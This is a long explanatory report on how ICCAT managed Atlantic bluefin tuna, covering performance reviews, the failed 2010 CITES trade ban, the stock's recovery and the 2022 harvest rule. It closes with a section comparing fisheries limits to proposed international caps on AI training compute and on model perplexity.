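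The Antarctic, Northwest Atlantic, southern Indian Ocean and western Pacific commissions have gone further and set up boarding schemes. The South Pacific commission has adopted a new boarding protocol, according to a Council of the EU document. In 2025, the eastern Pacific commission did not adopt an American and French proposal for a boarding scheme, its minutes show.

No ICCAT member that spoke in June 2025 opposed boarding in principle. The EU and Britain did not want another working group, and Japan worried about the cost of interpreters. Morocco wanted training and accreditation for inspectors. Guatemala feared that some countries would act on their own authority without standards approved by the commission. These points are reasonable, but a government that dislikes boarding can also use them to delay a scheme without openly opposing it.

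Brazil pointed out that members differ in their ability to enforce rules at sea, which may be the hardest problem. Countries with patrol ships would do most of the boarding, and others would mainly be boarded. In the western Pacific, only 17 of 33 members and other participants have said they intend to take part. Governments with large longline fleets also have reason to expect inspectors to visit their boats most often. Oceana, Pew and WWF suggest multinational inspection teams, which would give poorer countries a role, but the country that supplies the ship would still have a large say in where it patrols.

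## Independent reviews and the failed 2010 trade ban

In 2016 three outside reviewers told ICCAT that it needed a modern scheme for boarding vessels on the high seas. Ten years later its members were still discussing one. Reviews of the commissions are often blunt, but they are not binding. In 2010 some governments sought a stronger measure, an international trade ban on Atlantic bluefin that would have threatened sales to Japan, the main market for the fish.

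### Who reviews the commissions

Since 2006, countries in the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement have urged the commissions to hold regular independent reviews. The tuna commissions met in Kobe, Japan, in January 2007 and developed common terms for the reviews. David Balton, an American diplomat who had chaired talks among the agreement's members, provided the criteria. Reviewers examine the condition of the stocks, the quality of the data and science, and whether members' measures follow scientific advice. They also examine enforcement, decision-making, openness and finances, but the criteria set no pass mark.

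Each commission chooses its own reviewers. ICCAT appointed three experts in 2008. The southern bluefin commission (CCSBT) says it assessed itself that year and had Balton check the result. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's *Report of the IOTC Performance Review Panel* (2009) came from six member governments, two outside experts and an observer from a non-governmental organisation, so governments held most of the seats.

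ICCAT's panel had about 50 working days. ICCAT later told the United Nations that the panel had no time to visit the roughly 45 members, so it asked for their views in writing. The reviewers also had to discuss a provisional report with the commission's officers before finishing, but the final version was still critical.

### The 2008 verdict on ICCAT

The panel's members were Glenn Hurry, who ran Australia's fisheries authority and chaired the western Pacific tuna commission (WCPFC); Moritaka Hayashi, a Japanese professor of international law; and Jean-Jacques Maguire, a Canadian fisheries scientist. They wrote that management of eastern bluefin was "widely regarded as an international disgrace".

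The reviewers recommended immediately suspending all fishing for eastern bluefin, including fishing to supply the farms. Members were to lift the suspension only when each country could show that it controlled and reported its catch. The reviewers also asked ICCAT to consider closing the known spawning grounds during spawning. They had little hope of better data, because ICCAT had already passed so many resolutions on data that they found it "difficult to formulate a recommendation that might make a difference".

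The reviewers were less critical of how other stocks were managed. They thought the plan for western bluefin was sound if members followed it, but disliked a rule that let countries carry over unused catch of up to half their quota. They also considered the management of bigeye consistent with ICCAT's objectives. Scientists later found that bigeye was overfished, so an expert panel can also miss problems.

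The reviewers blamed ICCAT's members rather than ICCAT itself. They thought its rules were reasonably sound and would have worked if governments had supplied honest data and policed their boats. This is a fair account of the hidden catch, which made up more than half of the excess over scientific advice in 2007. It explains the high catch limits less well, because members adopted those at ICCAT's own meetings and under its own voting rules. A commission is also hard to separate from members who write its rules, pay its staff and send its scientists.

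### What members did with the advice

Two months after the review, ICCAT's members met in Marrakech and set the 22,000-tonne limit for 2009 instead of suspending the fishery. IUCN, a conservation body whose members include governments, complained that this was almost 50 percent above the recommended level (IUCN 2008), which is correct if measured from the top of the scientists' range. Sergi Tudela of WWF told The Independent that the decision left his organization "little choice but to look elsewhere to save this fishery from itself".

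ICCAT gave the recommendations to a working group on its future, which decided to review them together with several other documents (ICCAT 2009). The group met three times by 2012 and followed overall progress without reviewing each recommendation. A second group then took over to rewrite the convention, but not enough members have accepted its amendments for them to take effect.

The next review was much more favourable. Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar (2016), in *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review*, concluded that members had brought the eastern bluefin fishery under control. They counted three major stocks that were both too small and fished too hard in 2015, down from eight in 2008. But they criticised members for postponing decisions in search of consensus when they could have voted, and for managing bigeye and marlins poorly.

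The reviewers also noticed an unintended effect of stricter rules. ICCAT used to leave 600 tonnes of the eastern bluefin limit unassigned so that countries without a quota could report fish they caught by accident. After members removed this reserve, reports of bluefin from the central and southern Atlantic stopped. The reviewers suspected that countries there were still catching bluefin but not reporting it, because a report would bring them before the compliance committee.

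Of the three reviewers, Maguire had sat on the 2008 panel and Spencer had led EU delegations to tuna commissions. The EU had proposed the high bluefin limits of 2006 and then carried out much of the clean-up. Scientific assessments supported the reviewers' praise, but that praise would have been more persuasive from people with no such history.

This time ICCAT assigned each recommendation to a committee and put the list on its yearly agenda. The results were still patchy, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *International Fisheries Managers’ Response to Performance Reviews Insufficient* (2019), which looks at three tuna commissions.

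| Commission | Recommendations that members acted on | Recommendations that members had not carried out by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ICCAT | Simpler forms for shark and marlin data, stronger port rules, more frequent satellite position reports | Dividing the yellowfin limit into quotas, more observers on longliners, a better plan for Mediterranean swordfish |
| Eastern Pacific (IATTC) | A recovery plan for Pacific bluefin | Allowing some votes, more observers on longliners and small purse seiners |
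| Western Pacific (WCPFC) | Better data, a regional observer programme, port inspection rules | A range of penalties, limits on deaths of striped marlin |

Members accepted changes to forms and procedures more readily than cuts in anyone's catch. Pew concedes that the results are hard to quantify and gives no overall count of how many recommendations members carried out. It also campaigns for many of the same reforms. But its examples are specific enough to check. ICCAT's members still had not divided the yellowfin limit in November 2026.

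### Scoring 18 commissions

If the 2008 panel was right that good rules had failed because they were not followed, a commission's rules should be a poor guide to the condition of its fish. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, at the University of British Columbia, tested this in *Failing the high seas* (2010). They scored how well 18 commissions performed on paper against 26 criteria, each with up to ten yes-or-no questions. The average score was 57 percent, and the WCPFC scored highest, at 74 percent.

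To measure performance in practice, they scored 48 stocks managed by 14 of the commissions. A stock earned three points if it was at least as large as the size that gives maximum sustainable yield and fleets were not overfishing it. It earned one point if only one of these was true and none if neither was. The average score was 49 percent of the possible points, and two-thirds of the stocks were depleted or subject to overfishing. ICCAT scored 57 percent on paper and 37.5 percent in practice.

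The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That doesn't quite support Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly's conclusion that the scores had no connection. With only 14 commissions, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But the correlation drops to about 0.24 without the southern bluefin commission, whose score of zero was based on its single stock.

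The practical score has other weaknesses as a measure of management. A depleted stock that members have stopped overfishing gets one point out of three, however well they are now managing it. Nine of the 48 stocks were whales, which take decades to recover from hunting. The WCPFC had existed only since 2004, so its decisions had had little time to affect the condition of its tuna. The study is better evidence that many shared stocks were in poor condition in 2010 than that the commissions' rules made no difference.

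### Monaco's proposal to ban trade

Monaco took the bluefin problem to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which had 175 member countries. Listing a species in CITES Appendix I limits international trade to exceptional circumstances, which in practice rules out commercial trade, while Appendix II allows trade under permits. A listing needs the support of two-thirds of the countries present and voting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *15th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CoP15)* (2010). The countries that fished for bluefin could block a lower limit at ICCAT, but they were a small minority at CITES, although they could look for allies there.

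Monaco proposed listing bluefin in CITES Appendix I in October 2009. Under CITES guidelines, a commercially fished species can qualify if its population has fallen to a certain percentage of its historical level. That threshold ranges from 5 to 20 percent and is higher for species that reproduce slowly. The argument over bluefin was mostly about what to count as the historical level.

Bluefin qualified for the ban when measured against the stock as it would have been without fishing. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which supported the ban, cited ICCAT's own scientists, who found in October 2009 that both the eastern and western stocks were almost certainly below 15 percent of that level. In December the FAO convened 22 experts from 15 countries. UN News' *UN-backed experts propose ban in trading in endangered bluefin tuna* (2009) reported that a majority thought the evidence supported Appendix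 I, but the panel did not reach consensus. All the experts agreed that bluefin met the test for Appendix II.

The size of the unfished stock is a model estimate, because nobody surveyed bluefin before people began catching them. The decline is smaller when measured from the largest stock that scientists estimate for the decades before it. In ICCAT's 2014 assessment, as Spencer and colleagues report it, the eastern spawning stock reached just over 300,000 tonnes in the late 1950s and early 1970s, then fell by roughly half, to about 150,000 tonnes by 2005 and 2006. If 150,000 tonnes was 15 percent of the unfished stock, the unfished stock weighed a million tonnes. This is possible, since Mediterranean fishers had been catching bluefin for many centuries before 1950.

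The test also measures decline rather than the risk of extinction. A spawning stock of 150,000 tonnes would contain a million fish if they averaged 150 kilograms each. So bluefin could meet the rule for Appendix I, and Japan could still reasonably deny that the species was about to disappear.

### The vote in Doha

Delegates debated the proposal in Doha, Qatar, on 18 March 2010. Monaco said that bluefin had declined for 20 years under ICCAT and their average size had halved, according to CITES's *Compte rendu résumé de la huitième séance du Comité I* (2010). The United States, Norway and Kenya supported the ban. Norway wanted a provision for lifting the ban after ten years if the species' condition justified it.

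Most opponents said that ICCAT was the right body to manage bluefin and had already changed course. Canada admitted that earlier catch limits for eastern bluefin had been higher than scientists recommended, but said ICCAT now followed the advice. Japan pointed to a cut of about 40 percent in the catch limit and offered to support a fishing ban through ICCAT if one became necessary. It also feared that a trade ban on bluefin would lead to bans on other tunas. Japan bought three-quarters of the world's bluefin catch and had lobbied hard against the proposal, according to Fox News' *No U.N. Love for Endangered Bluefin Tuna*.

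CITES does not regulate sales within a country. WWF and the wildlife trade group TRAFFIC said this would protect fishers' livelihoods. Japan and Turkey called it unfair, because countries with large home markets could keep fishing while exporters lost their income. The objection has some force for a country such as Tunisia, which depended on exports. Canada also noted that any CITES member can exempt itself from a listing by entering a reservation. If Japan and its main suppliers had all done so, they could have kept trading with one another.

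The EU proposed that CITES list bluefin but delay the ban until May 2011, after a committee had judged what ICCAT did at its November 2010 meeting. CITES could drop the listing if ICCAT had adopted a recovery plan with limits that followed the scientific advice and had shown that its members would comply. Japan objected that CITES rules do not let a species leave Appendix I without first moving to Appendix II. *A fine kettle of fish* (2010), a press release from the French campaign group Robin des Bois, suggests that the procedural questions raised by the EU's amendments had irritated some delegations for days.

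Libya then accused the FAO of letting politics dominate its science and demanded an immediate vote. The EU and Monaco wanted more time to negotiate, but delegates voted to end the debate. African countries supported ending it by 26 to 6 and Asian countries by 22 to 2, while European countries opposed it by 32 to 5. Iceland obtained a secret ballot on the proposals themselves, so no government had to defend its vote at home.

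| Question | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the debate | 72 | 53 | 3 | 58% |
| List bluefin with the EU's delay | 43 | 72 | 14 | 37% |
| List bluefin as Monaco proposed | 20 | 68 | 30 | 23% |

Neither proposal came near two-thirds. If every country that abstained had supported Monaco, its share would have risen only to 42 percent.

Doubts about the bluefin science probably did not decide the outcome. The conference considered six proposals for commercially exploited marine species and adopted none, according to FAO's *Update on the 15th CITES Conference of Parties* (2010). FAO's experts had judged that three met the criteria and had partly supported a fourth. Many governments seem to have opposed using CITES to regulate commercial fisheries at all.

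### Whether the threat worked

Before the vote, ICCAT's members lowered the 2010 limit from the planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500, within the range that scientists had advised. They agreed to the cut in Recife, Brazil, in November 2009, a month after Monaco filed its proposal. At that meeting they also shortened the purse seine season to one month and required large cuts in fishing capacity, according to the history of ICCAT's measures that CITES circulated.

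The timing suggests that the proposed trade ban mattered. In 2008 members had the same scientific advice and a scathing review, but they set a limit well above the advice. A year later, when they also faced a possible trade ban, they followed the advice. According to ICCAT's published minutes, Libya said at a meeting shortly before Doha that members should stop setting limits too high and that the compliance committee needed to be firmer because of the coming CITES meeting. Libya used the threat of a ban to argue for stricter rules weeks before it helped to defeat the ban.

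Other pressures were also growing. Scientists had repeated their warnings, the 2008 review had embarrassed governments, and the EU had shifted far enough to support a conditional ban. In its 2019 brief, Pew says that management improved "perhaps" because of the review and the push for a trade ban. Catch limits also stayed close to the scientific advice after the ban failed. Governments may have come to accept lower limits or expected another proposal at a later CITES conference.

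An earlier attempt is less encouraging. Kenya's delegate recalled in Doha that supporters of a similar proposal withdrew it in 1992 and that ICCAT's management did not improve afterwards. ICCAT did introduce trade documents for bluefin that year, but the catches that caused the later crisis came after that. A threat may produce only a brief improvement if governments believe it has passed.

### Import bans and European warnings

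ICCAT had used trade restrictions itself, mostly against small countries. In 1996 it told members to stop importing Atlantic bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose boats were fishing outside its rules. Importers could do this because the trade documents showed which country's boats had caught the fish. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and in 1999 members lifted its ban and imposed one on a fellow member, Equatorial Guinea.

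The large bluefin countries got easier terms. When the European Community exceeded its quota in 2007, ICCAT members deducted the excess from later quotas but let the Community postpone most of the repayment. A ban on European bluefin would have needed the support of governments that traded with Europe and in some cases had overfished themselves. ICCAT later became stricter. In Doha, Japan cited a farm that had to release 840 tonnes of live tuna, equal to 6 percent of the 2010 catch limit, because of a breach of the rules.

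A large importer can also act without a fisheries commission's consent. Since 2010 the EU has required foreign governments to certify that fish sold in the EU were caught legally. If a government does too little about illegal fishing, the European Commission can issue a formal warning (a "yellow card"). If nothing improves, the EU can ban imports of fish caught by that country's boats (a "red card"). It banned imports from Belize, Cambodia and Guinea in 2014 and from Sri Lanka in 2015. Belize and Sri Lanka reformed their controls, and the EU lifted both bans within two years. South Korea, a much larger fishing power, strengthened its laws after a warning in 2013 and avoided a ban.

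These penalties work best on countries that sell a lot of fish to Europe, and one country's ban may only redirect the trade to other buyers. The EU cannot give itself a yellow card, although its own boats and farms were central to the bluefin scandals. A ban adopted by all members of a commission would leave fewer places to sell the fish. The WCPFC's 2012 reviewers suggested exploring trade measures of this kind, but according to Pew, its members had not done so by 2019.

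## How eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna recovered

In November 2009, four months before the vote on a trade ban, ICCAT's members considered closing the eastern bluefin fishery. They could not agree to close it and instead cut the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes, according to RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota*. Lawson and Smith (2023) write in *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catches* that this was the first limit for this stock in line with scientific advice. Sixteen years later, members set a limit of 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, 19.3 percent above the previous one and far higher than any limit from the years of overfishing.

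| Fishing year | Limit per year | Scientific advice | Catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13,500 t | 8,500 to 15,000 t | 11,340 t |
| 2011 to 2014 | About 13,000 t | Close to the limit | 9,775 to 13,262 t |
| 2015 | 16,142 t | Gradual increase, in disputed steps | 16,215 t |
| 2016 | About 19,000 t | Same advice | 19,413 t |
| 2017 | About 23,700 t | Same advice | 23,667 t |
| 2018 to 2022 | Rising to 36,000 t by 2020, then unchanged | Disputed; 28,000 t or less for continued growth, according to Pew | 27,783 to 35,100 t |
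| 2023 to 2025 | 40,570 t | 40,570 t | 39,244 t in 2023; 39,427 t in 2024 |
| 2026 to 2028 | 48,403 t | 48,403 t by the agreed rule; 45,191 t by a revised version | |

The catch figures come from ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, a summary by its scientists. The figures include large estimates of unreported catch up to 2007 but no such estimates for later years.

The catch limit for 2026 is close to the 50,000 tonnes a year that scientists think the fleets took in the early 2000s, when the stock was shrinking, but the stock is now much larger. Lazat and Bjørndal (2016), in *The Eastern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, put the spawning stock at 148,995 tonnes in 2001, its lowest point, and 585,193 tonnes in 2013. A catch of 50,000 tonnes is about a third of the 2001 spawning stock and less than a tenth of the 2013 stock.

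### Measures that changed together

Between 2006 and 2010, members changed almost every rule of the fishery. They shortened the purse seine season to one month, raised the minimum size to protect young fish, banned spotter planes and required governments to shrink their fleets. They deducted some past overcatch from later quotas. They introduced catch documents, put observers on purse seiners and later required cameras at the farms.

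With one stock and so many simultaneous changes, nobody can measure what each rule contributed. But the lower catch limit accounts for about a third of the fall in the catch. By the scientists' figures, the catch dropped from 61,001 tonnes in 2007 to 11,340 in 2010, or by about 49,700 tonnes, while the limit fell by 16,000 tonnes. The rest of the drop came from fleets that had been far over the limit and were now below it.

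That split depends on the assumption that hidden catches ended in 2008. If fleets took 32,600 tonnes in 2010, as Mielgo Bregazzi's trade figures imply, the catch fell by only 28,400 tonnes, and the cut in the limit accounts for more than half of that drop. On either estimate, both the limit and its enforcement mattered.

The fleet cuts look less impressive. In 2013 Turkey still had 302 bluefin vessels for a quota of 557 tonnes, according to a source that Lazat and Bjørndal cite. On paper, nine of them fished and the other 293 assisted. That gave each of the nine about 62 tonnes, just above the 50 a large boat needs to make a profit. Tunisia had 21 boats with permits for about 50 tonnes each, although a single haul can bring in 100 to 200. Such boats could still catch far more than their quotas, so if anything held them to those limits, it was the controls on catches.

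### Why the stock grew so fast

The 2006 plan set a deadline of the end of 2022 for rebuilding the stock, but the spawning stock had already roughly quadrupled by 2013. Lower catches cannot have caused this growth by producing more young fish, because eastern bluefin first breed at about four years old. Fish that hatched in the summer of 2010, the first season under the lower limit that matched the scientific advice, could not join the spawning stock until 2014.

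The growth therefore came from fish that were already alive and that the fleets stopped catching. The more of these fish there were, the faster the stock could recover, and assessments show unusually many young fish from 1990 to the early 2000s. Strong year classes and lower catches can both help explain the recovery, because without the cuts, boats and farms would probably have taken most of those fish too.

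But the strong year classes may be partly a product of the model used to estimate them. In ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting* (2026), bluefin scientists point out that these year classes coincide with the years of large illegal catches. Fitting a model to those catches may lead it to overestimate births. The scientists doubted that fish length and age samples from that time could independently confirm the births, and suggested looking for the same pattern in western Atlantic data.

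Earlier assessments may also have underestimated the stock. The 2008 assessment, for example, relied on very incomplete data. But the recovery does not refute the warnings of collapse, because scientists were warning about a fishery that took 50,000 tonnes or more a year, and the catch then fell by up to four-fifths.

Scientists still can't say how large the stock is. At the July 2026 meeting, they found that estimates of its total size depended heavily on technical assumptions, including one about how readily Norwegian purse seiners once caught the largest fish. ICCAT therefore lists the stock's maximum sustainable yield as unknown and doesn't say whether the stock has reached the biomass the 2006 plan aimed for.

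The evidence on trends and fishing pressure is better. In ten versions of the model, which the meeting treated as preliminary, the spawning stock grew by about 21 percent on average from 2021 to 2024. These versions gave a 2024 fishing rate of 73 percent of F0.1, the cautious rate that scientists had used in 2008, and a 1.8 percent chance of overfishing. Less reassuringly, the average number of young fish joining the stock in 2020 to 2023 was about 30 percent lower than in the four years before.

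### Did catch limits help other stocks?

One stock's recovery isn't enough to show that catch limits work in general. In 2017, Pons and colleagues compared tuna and billfish stocks around the world. According to Lawson and Smith's summary of the results, catch limits were associated with growing stocks and less fishing. Minimum size limits for fish also helped predict a stock's condition, but closed seasons and limits on fleet size did not.

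Comparisons between stocks with and without catch limits are hard to interpret because commissions usually limit the catch only once a stock is in trouble. A stock with a limit can look worse than one without just because it started out worse. Species that grow fast or cost a lot to catch may also stay healthy whatever a commission does.

Lawson and Smith tried to get around this by estimating what would have happened without a limit. They compared each stock that had a limit with a weighted average of stocks that had none, choosing the weights so that fishing pressure on the two had been closely matched before the limit took effect. They used the difference between the two afterwards to estimate the limit's effect. They studied seven stocks, all managed by ICCAT, and obtained a credible comparison of fishing pressure for five.

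| Stock | Year of first limit | Fishing pressure compared with the blend | Outside the 90% prediction range | Holds up when the blend changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic swordfish | 1997 | Lower | No | Yes |
| South Atlantic albacore | 1998 | Lower | Yes | No |
| North Atlantic albacore | 2001 | Lower | Yes | No |
| Eastern bluefin | 1999 | Higher | No | Yes |
| Atlantic bigeye | 2005 | Higher | Yes | No |

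None of the five results passes both tests, so the study gives only modest support to either conclusion. The clearest benefit was for North Atlantic albacore. At the end of the period, fleets were fishing it at about 54 percent of the rate that gives maximum sustainable yield, compared with 146 percent in the blend.

The result for eastern bluefin doesn't mean limiting the catch made fleets fish harder. The data end in 2012, so for most of the period the limits were too high and fleets exceeded them anyway. Fishing pressure also began to diverge from the blend around 1994, five years before the first limit. Lawson and Smith suggest that fleets may have been racing to catch fish before a limit arrived, though the limit may equally have been a response to the heavier fishing. ICCAT's 1994 rule gave governments a reason to race because it measured each country's cut against its own recent catch.

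Fleets were overfishing the two stocks that did worse than their blends most heavily when the limits began. They were fishing bluefin at more than three times the rate that gives MSY. A limit may do less good once a fleet has grown that large, but two stocks are too few to establish this.

### The disputed increases of 2014 and 2017

As the stock grew, members raised the limit faster than some conservation groups thought safe. In 2014 they set a limit of 15,821 tonnes for 2015, plus 321 tonnes for certain countries, and agreed to raise it by about 20 percent in each of the next two years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *ICCAT Ignores Science and Increases Quota for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* argued that following the advice meant keeping the old limit through 2016. The scientists had allowed for a gradual increase, but their wording was ambiguous and members read it generously. "Ignores science" therefore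 seems too strong a criticism of the decision to raise the limit, but a fairer one of how fast members raised it.

In 2017, ICCAT members agreed to raise the catch limit by 52 percent, to 36,000 tonnes by 2020, which led to a dispute over what the limit was meant to achieve. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* objected that the latest assessment had not confirmed a recovery, and that scientists had put the highest catch at which the stock would keep growing at 28,000 tonnes. ICCAT maintained that it had followed its scientists' advice, and a 2023 European Union regulation says the same of the management plan that members adopted in 2018.

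Both sides could be right, because a stock can shrink without overfishing. Suppose the invented stock from the first section has grown to 300,000 tonnes, above the 200,000 that gives MSY. Fishing at the MSY rate of 20 percent takes 60,000 tonnes, but the surplus is only 30,000, so the stock falls by 30,000 tonnes in a year. Pew wanted the bluefin stock to keep growing. ICCAT's scientists had based their advice on a fishing rate, F0.1, and a catch limit can keep fishing within that rate while the stock declines toward its long-term level.

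Later estimates support ICCAT's position, though not decisively. Scientists put fishing pressure in the years up to 2020 at 81 percent of F0.1, with a range of 48 to 162 percent. The spawning stock seems to have grown after 2020 instead of declining. Pew's caution was still reasonable in 2017, when nobody had a reliable estimate of the stock's size.

### A rule agreed in advance

Disputes like these led members to adopt a management procedure for both Atlantic bluefin stocks in 2022. The preamble to the measure by ICCAT (2022) admits that the commission often had difficulty deciding limits from its scientists' advice, and that the scientists had difficulty giving robust advice from poor data. The members and scientists worked as follows:

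1. Scientists built 48 computer models of the Atlantic, each with different assumptions about matters such as the size of the stocks and past numbers of young fish.
2. They tried out candidate rules in these simulated oceans. Each rule set catch limits for 30 years, and they repeated the test 48 times in every model, which makes 2,304 runs per rule.
3. They adjusted the rules until each met a chosen standard. Lauretta (2022), for example, describes a rival candidate in versions with a 60 percent and a 70 percent chance of success.
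4. Members compared the results and chose a rule called BR, in its 60 percent version.
5. Every three years scientists put new survey and fishery data into the rule, and the result becomes the next limit.

The 60 percent is the chance that a stock will be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing at the end of the 30 years, in 2052. Members also wanted no more than a 15 percent chance that either stock would fall below 40 percent of its MSY biomass. They applied this test only from the eleventh year, because some of the simulated stocks start depleted and need time to recover.

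The rule for the eastern stock uses five yearly measures of fish abundance, called indices. Three come from scientific surveys, two that count fish from aircraft and one that counts larvae in the Mediterranean. The other two are catch rates from Moroccan and Portuguese traps and from Japanese longliners. Scientists scale each index so that its average in a reference period is 1, combine the indices into a weighted average, and then average the result over three years. National catch reports, which caused much trouble in earlier assessments, do not enter the calculation directly. Changes in fishing can still distort the result, which is why scientists left out the trap data for 2023 and 2024.

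An invented rule of the same shape shows how the index becomes a limit. Let I be the combined index. The target catch is:

target = 40,000 × I if I is at least 1, and 40,000 × I² if I is below 1

The square makes the target fall faster than the stock when fish are scarce. To avoid sudden changes, the limit then moves only part of the way:

new limit = old limit × √(target / old limit)

As in the real eastern rule, the limit cannot rise by more than 20 percent or fall by more than 35 percent at a time, and it stays put if the change would be under 1,000 tonnes. With an old limit of 40,000 tonnes, the results are:

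| Index | Target | Limit before the caps | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 64,000 t | 50,596 t | 48,000 t (capped at +20%) |
| 1.2 | 48,000 t | 43,818 t | 43,818 t |
| 1.02 | 40,800 t | 40,398 t | 40,000 t (change too small) |
| 0.8 | 25,600 t | 32,000 t | 32,000 t |
| 0.5 | 10,000 t | 20,000 t | 26,000 t (capped at −35%) |

The caps protect boat owners from sudden losses, but they slow the response to a crisis. If the index stays at 0.5, the limit falls to 26,000 tonnes, then to 16,900 three years later and 13,000 three years after that. Even then, the limit is still above the target. The simulations are meant to show whether a stock can withstand such delays, but they can do so only to the extent that the 48 models resemble the real ocean.

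### What members still bargain over

Agreeing on a rule first should make a low limit easier to accept, because members commit before they know who will want an exception. But the results that members compared in 2022 included the limit each candidate rule would produce in its first three years. The designers also tripled the weight of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the typical western limit in the 2030s. Some of the bargaining over tonnes had therefore shifted to the design of the rule.

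The design also influenced the 2026 increase in the eastern limit. The formula adopted in 2022 contains a multiplier that rises by half between 2023 and 2026, a planned increase in fishing pressure that the simulations had taken into account. Working back from the two published limits with this formula suggests that the combined index fell by between 8 and 16 percent between the two calculations. If so, the limit rose because of the planned increase, not because the surveys found more fish. Europêche, however, attributed the higher limit to the stock's good health.

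Members can depart from the result in exceptional circumstances, such as missing data, catches above the limit, or evidence that the stock is outside the range of states treated as plausible in the simulations. In 2025 a genetic study raised the question of whether such circumstances existed. Researchers had compared the DNA of about 9,000 adult bluefin from the western Atlantic with that of about 4,000 larvae from the Gulf of Mexico and found 56 pairs of parent and offspring. Such pairs turn up more often when there are fewer adults, so researchers can use the number of matches to estimate the size of the stock without relying on catch rates. The result suggested that the western stock was larger than most of the models had assumed.

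The scientists could not agree on whether this was exceptional. According to slides the scientific committee showed delegates (ICCAT, 2025), some pointed out that the estimate lay within the range already tested. Others replied that it substantially changed their view of the stock and affected how well the rule would work. The committee therefore gave members the results of both the agreed rule and a version adjusted to the new evidence.

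| | Eastern limit | Western limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed rule | 48,403 t | 2,568 t |
| Adjusted rule | 45,191 t | 2,963 t |
| Members' decision | 48,403 t | 3,081.6 t |

Members took the higher of the two figures in the east and exceeded both in the west, where they set the limit 20 percent above the agreed rule's result. *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), on the blog One Angler's Voyage, quotes a post by the conservation-backed website Harveststrategies.org, which says members debated ten formal proposals over several days and complains that scientists revised the rule before deciding whether the circumstances were exceptional. WWF warned that political pressure was overriding the procedure. The western excess is only about 500 tonnes and probably does little harm to the fish, as the blog concedes, but offering two answers let delegates choose the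 advice they preferred, as they had done with ranges. When southern bluefin scientists faced an exceptional circumstance in 2026, they recommended a single figure, and members adopted it.

The procedure does not divide the limit among members either, and they spent much of the same meeting on quotas. But it means they don't have to argue about the total in most years. Before the November 2026 meeting, Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026) reported that bluefin quotas were stable and would not change, which left delegates free to discuss tropical tunas, swordfish and sharks. ICCAT has also adopted procedures for North Atlantic albacore, North Atlantic swordfish and western Atlantic skipjack, and plans one for southern albacore by 2029.

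Scientists are due to review the bluefin procedure and calculate the next limits in 2028. Both eastern limits it has produced so far were increases, of 13 and 19 percent. Members have not yet faced a calculated limit that would cut their catch by a third.

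## What fisheries suggest about limits on AI computing power

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations to adjust its internal settings, and more calculations have generally produced more capable models. Governments could therefore slow AI development by limiting the calculations or the chips that perform them.

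*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws on arms control treaties to design a cap on AI computing power. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) draws on emissions trading. Fisheries are another useful comparison because governments have spent decades limiting a profitable activity, dividing up the allowance and reporting their own use.

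### What the proposals would limit

Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that is often used for comparison, can perform 989 trillion a second at a standard level of precision. A cap can limit the operations in one training run, the speed of a group of linked chips, or the number of chips in the world.

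Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent AI much smarter than humans until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty sets these thresholds:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
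| Training run below 10²² operations | Free |
| Chips linked together with more power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban would have stopped the leading developers at once. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Other drafts set higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), two more drafts would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵. The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the top of the range that scientists advised for bluefin in 2008 was less than twice the bottom.

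*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti and Wasil, comes closest to a fisheries commission. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

A ceiling on each training run does not limit the number of runs, just as the closed season for tuna in the eastern Pacific does not limit the number of boats.

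### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen that limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

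Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4. A limit would forbid developers to go below a set perplexity.

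Perplexity falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more chips, so a limit on perplexity covers improvements that a compute cap misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

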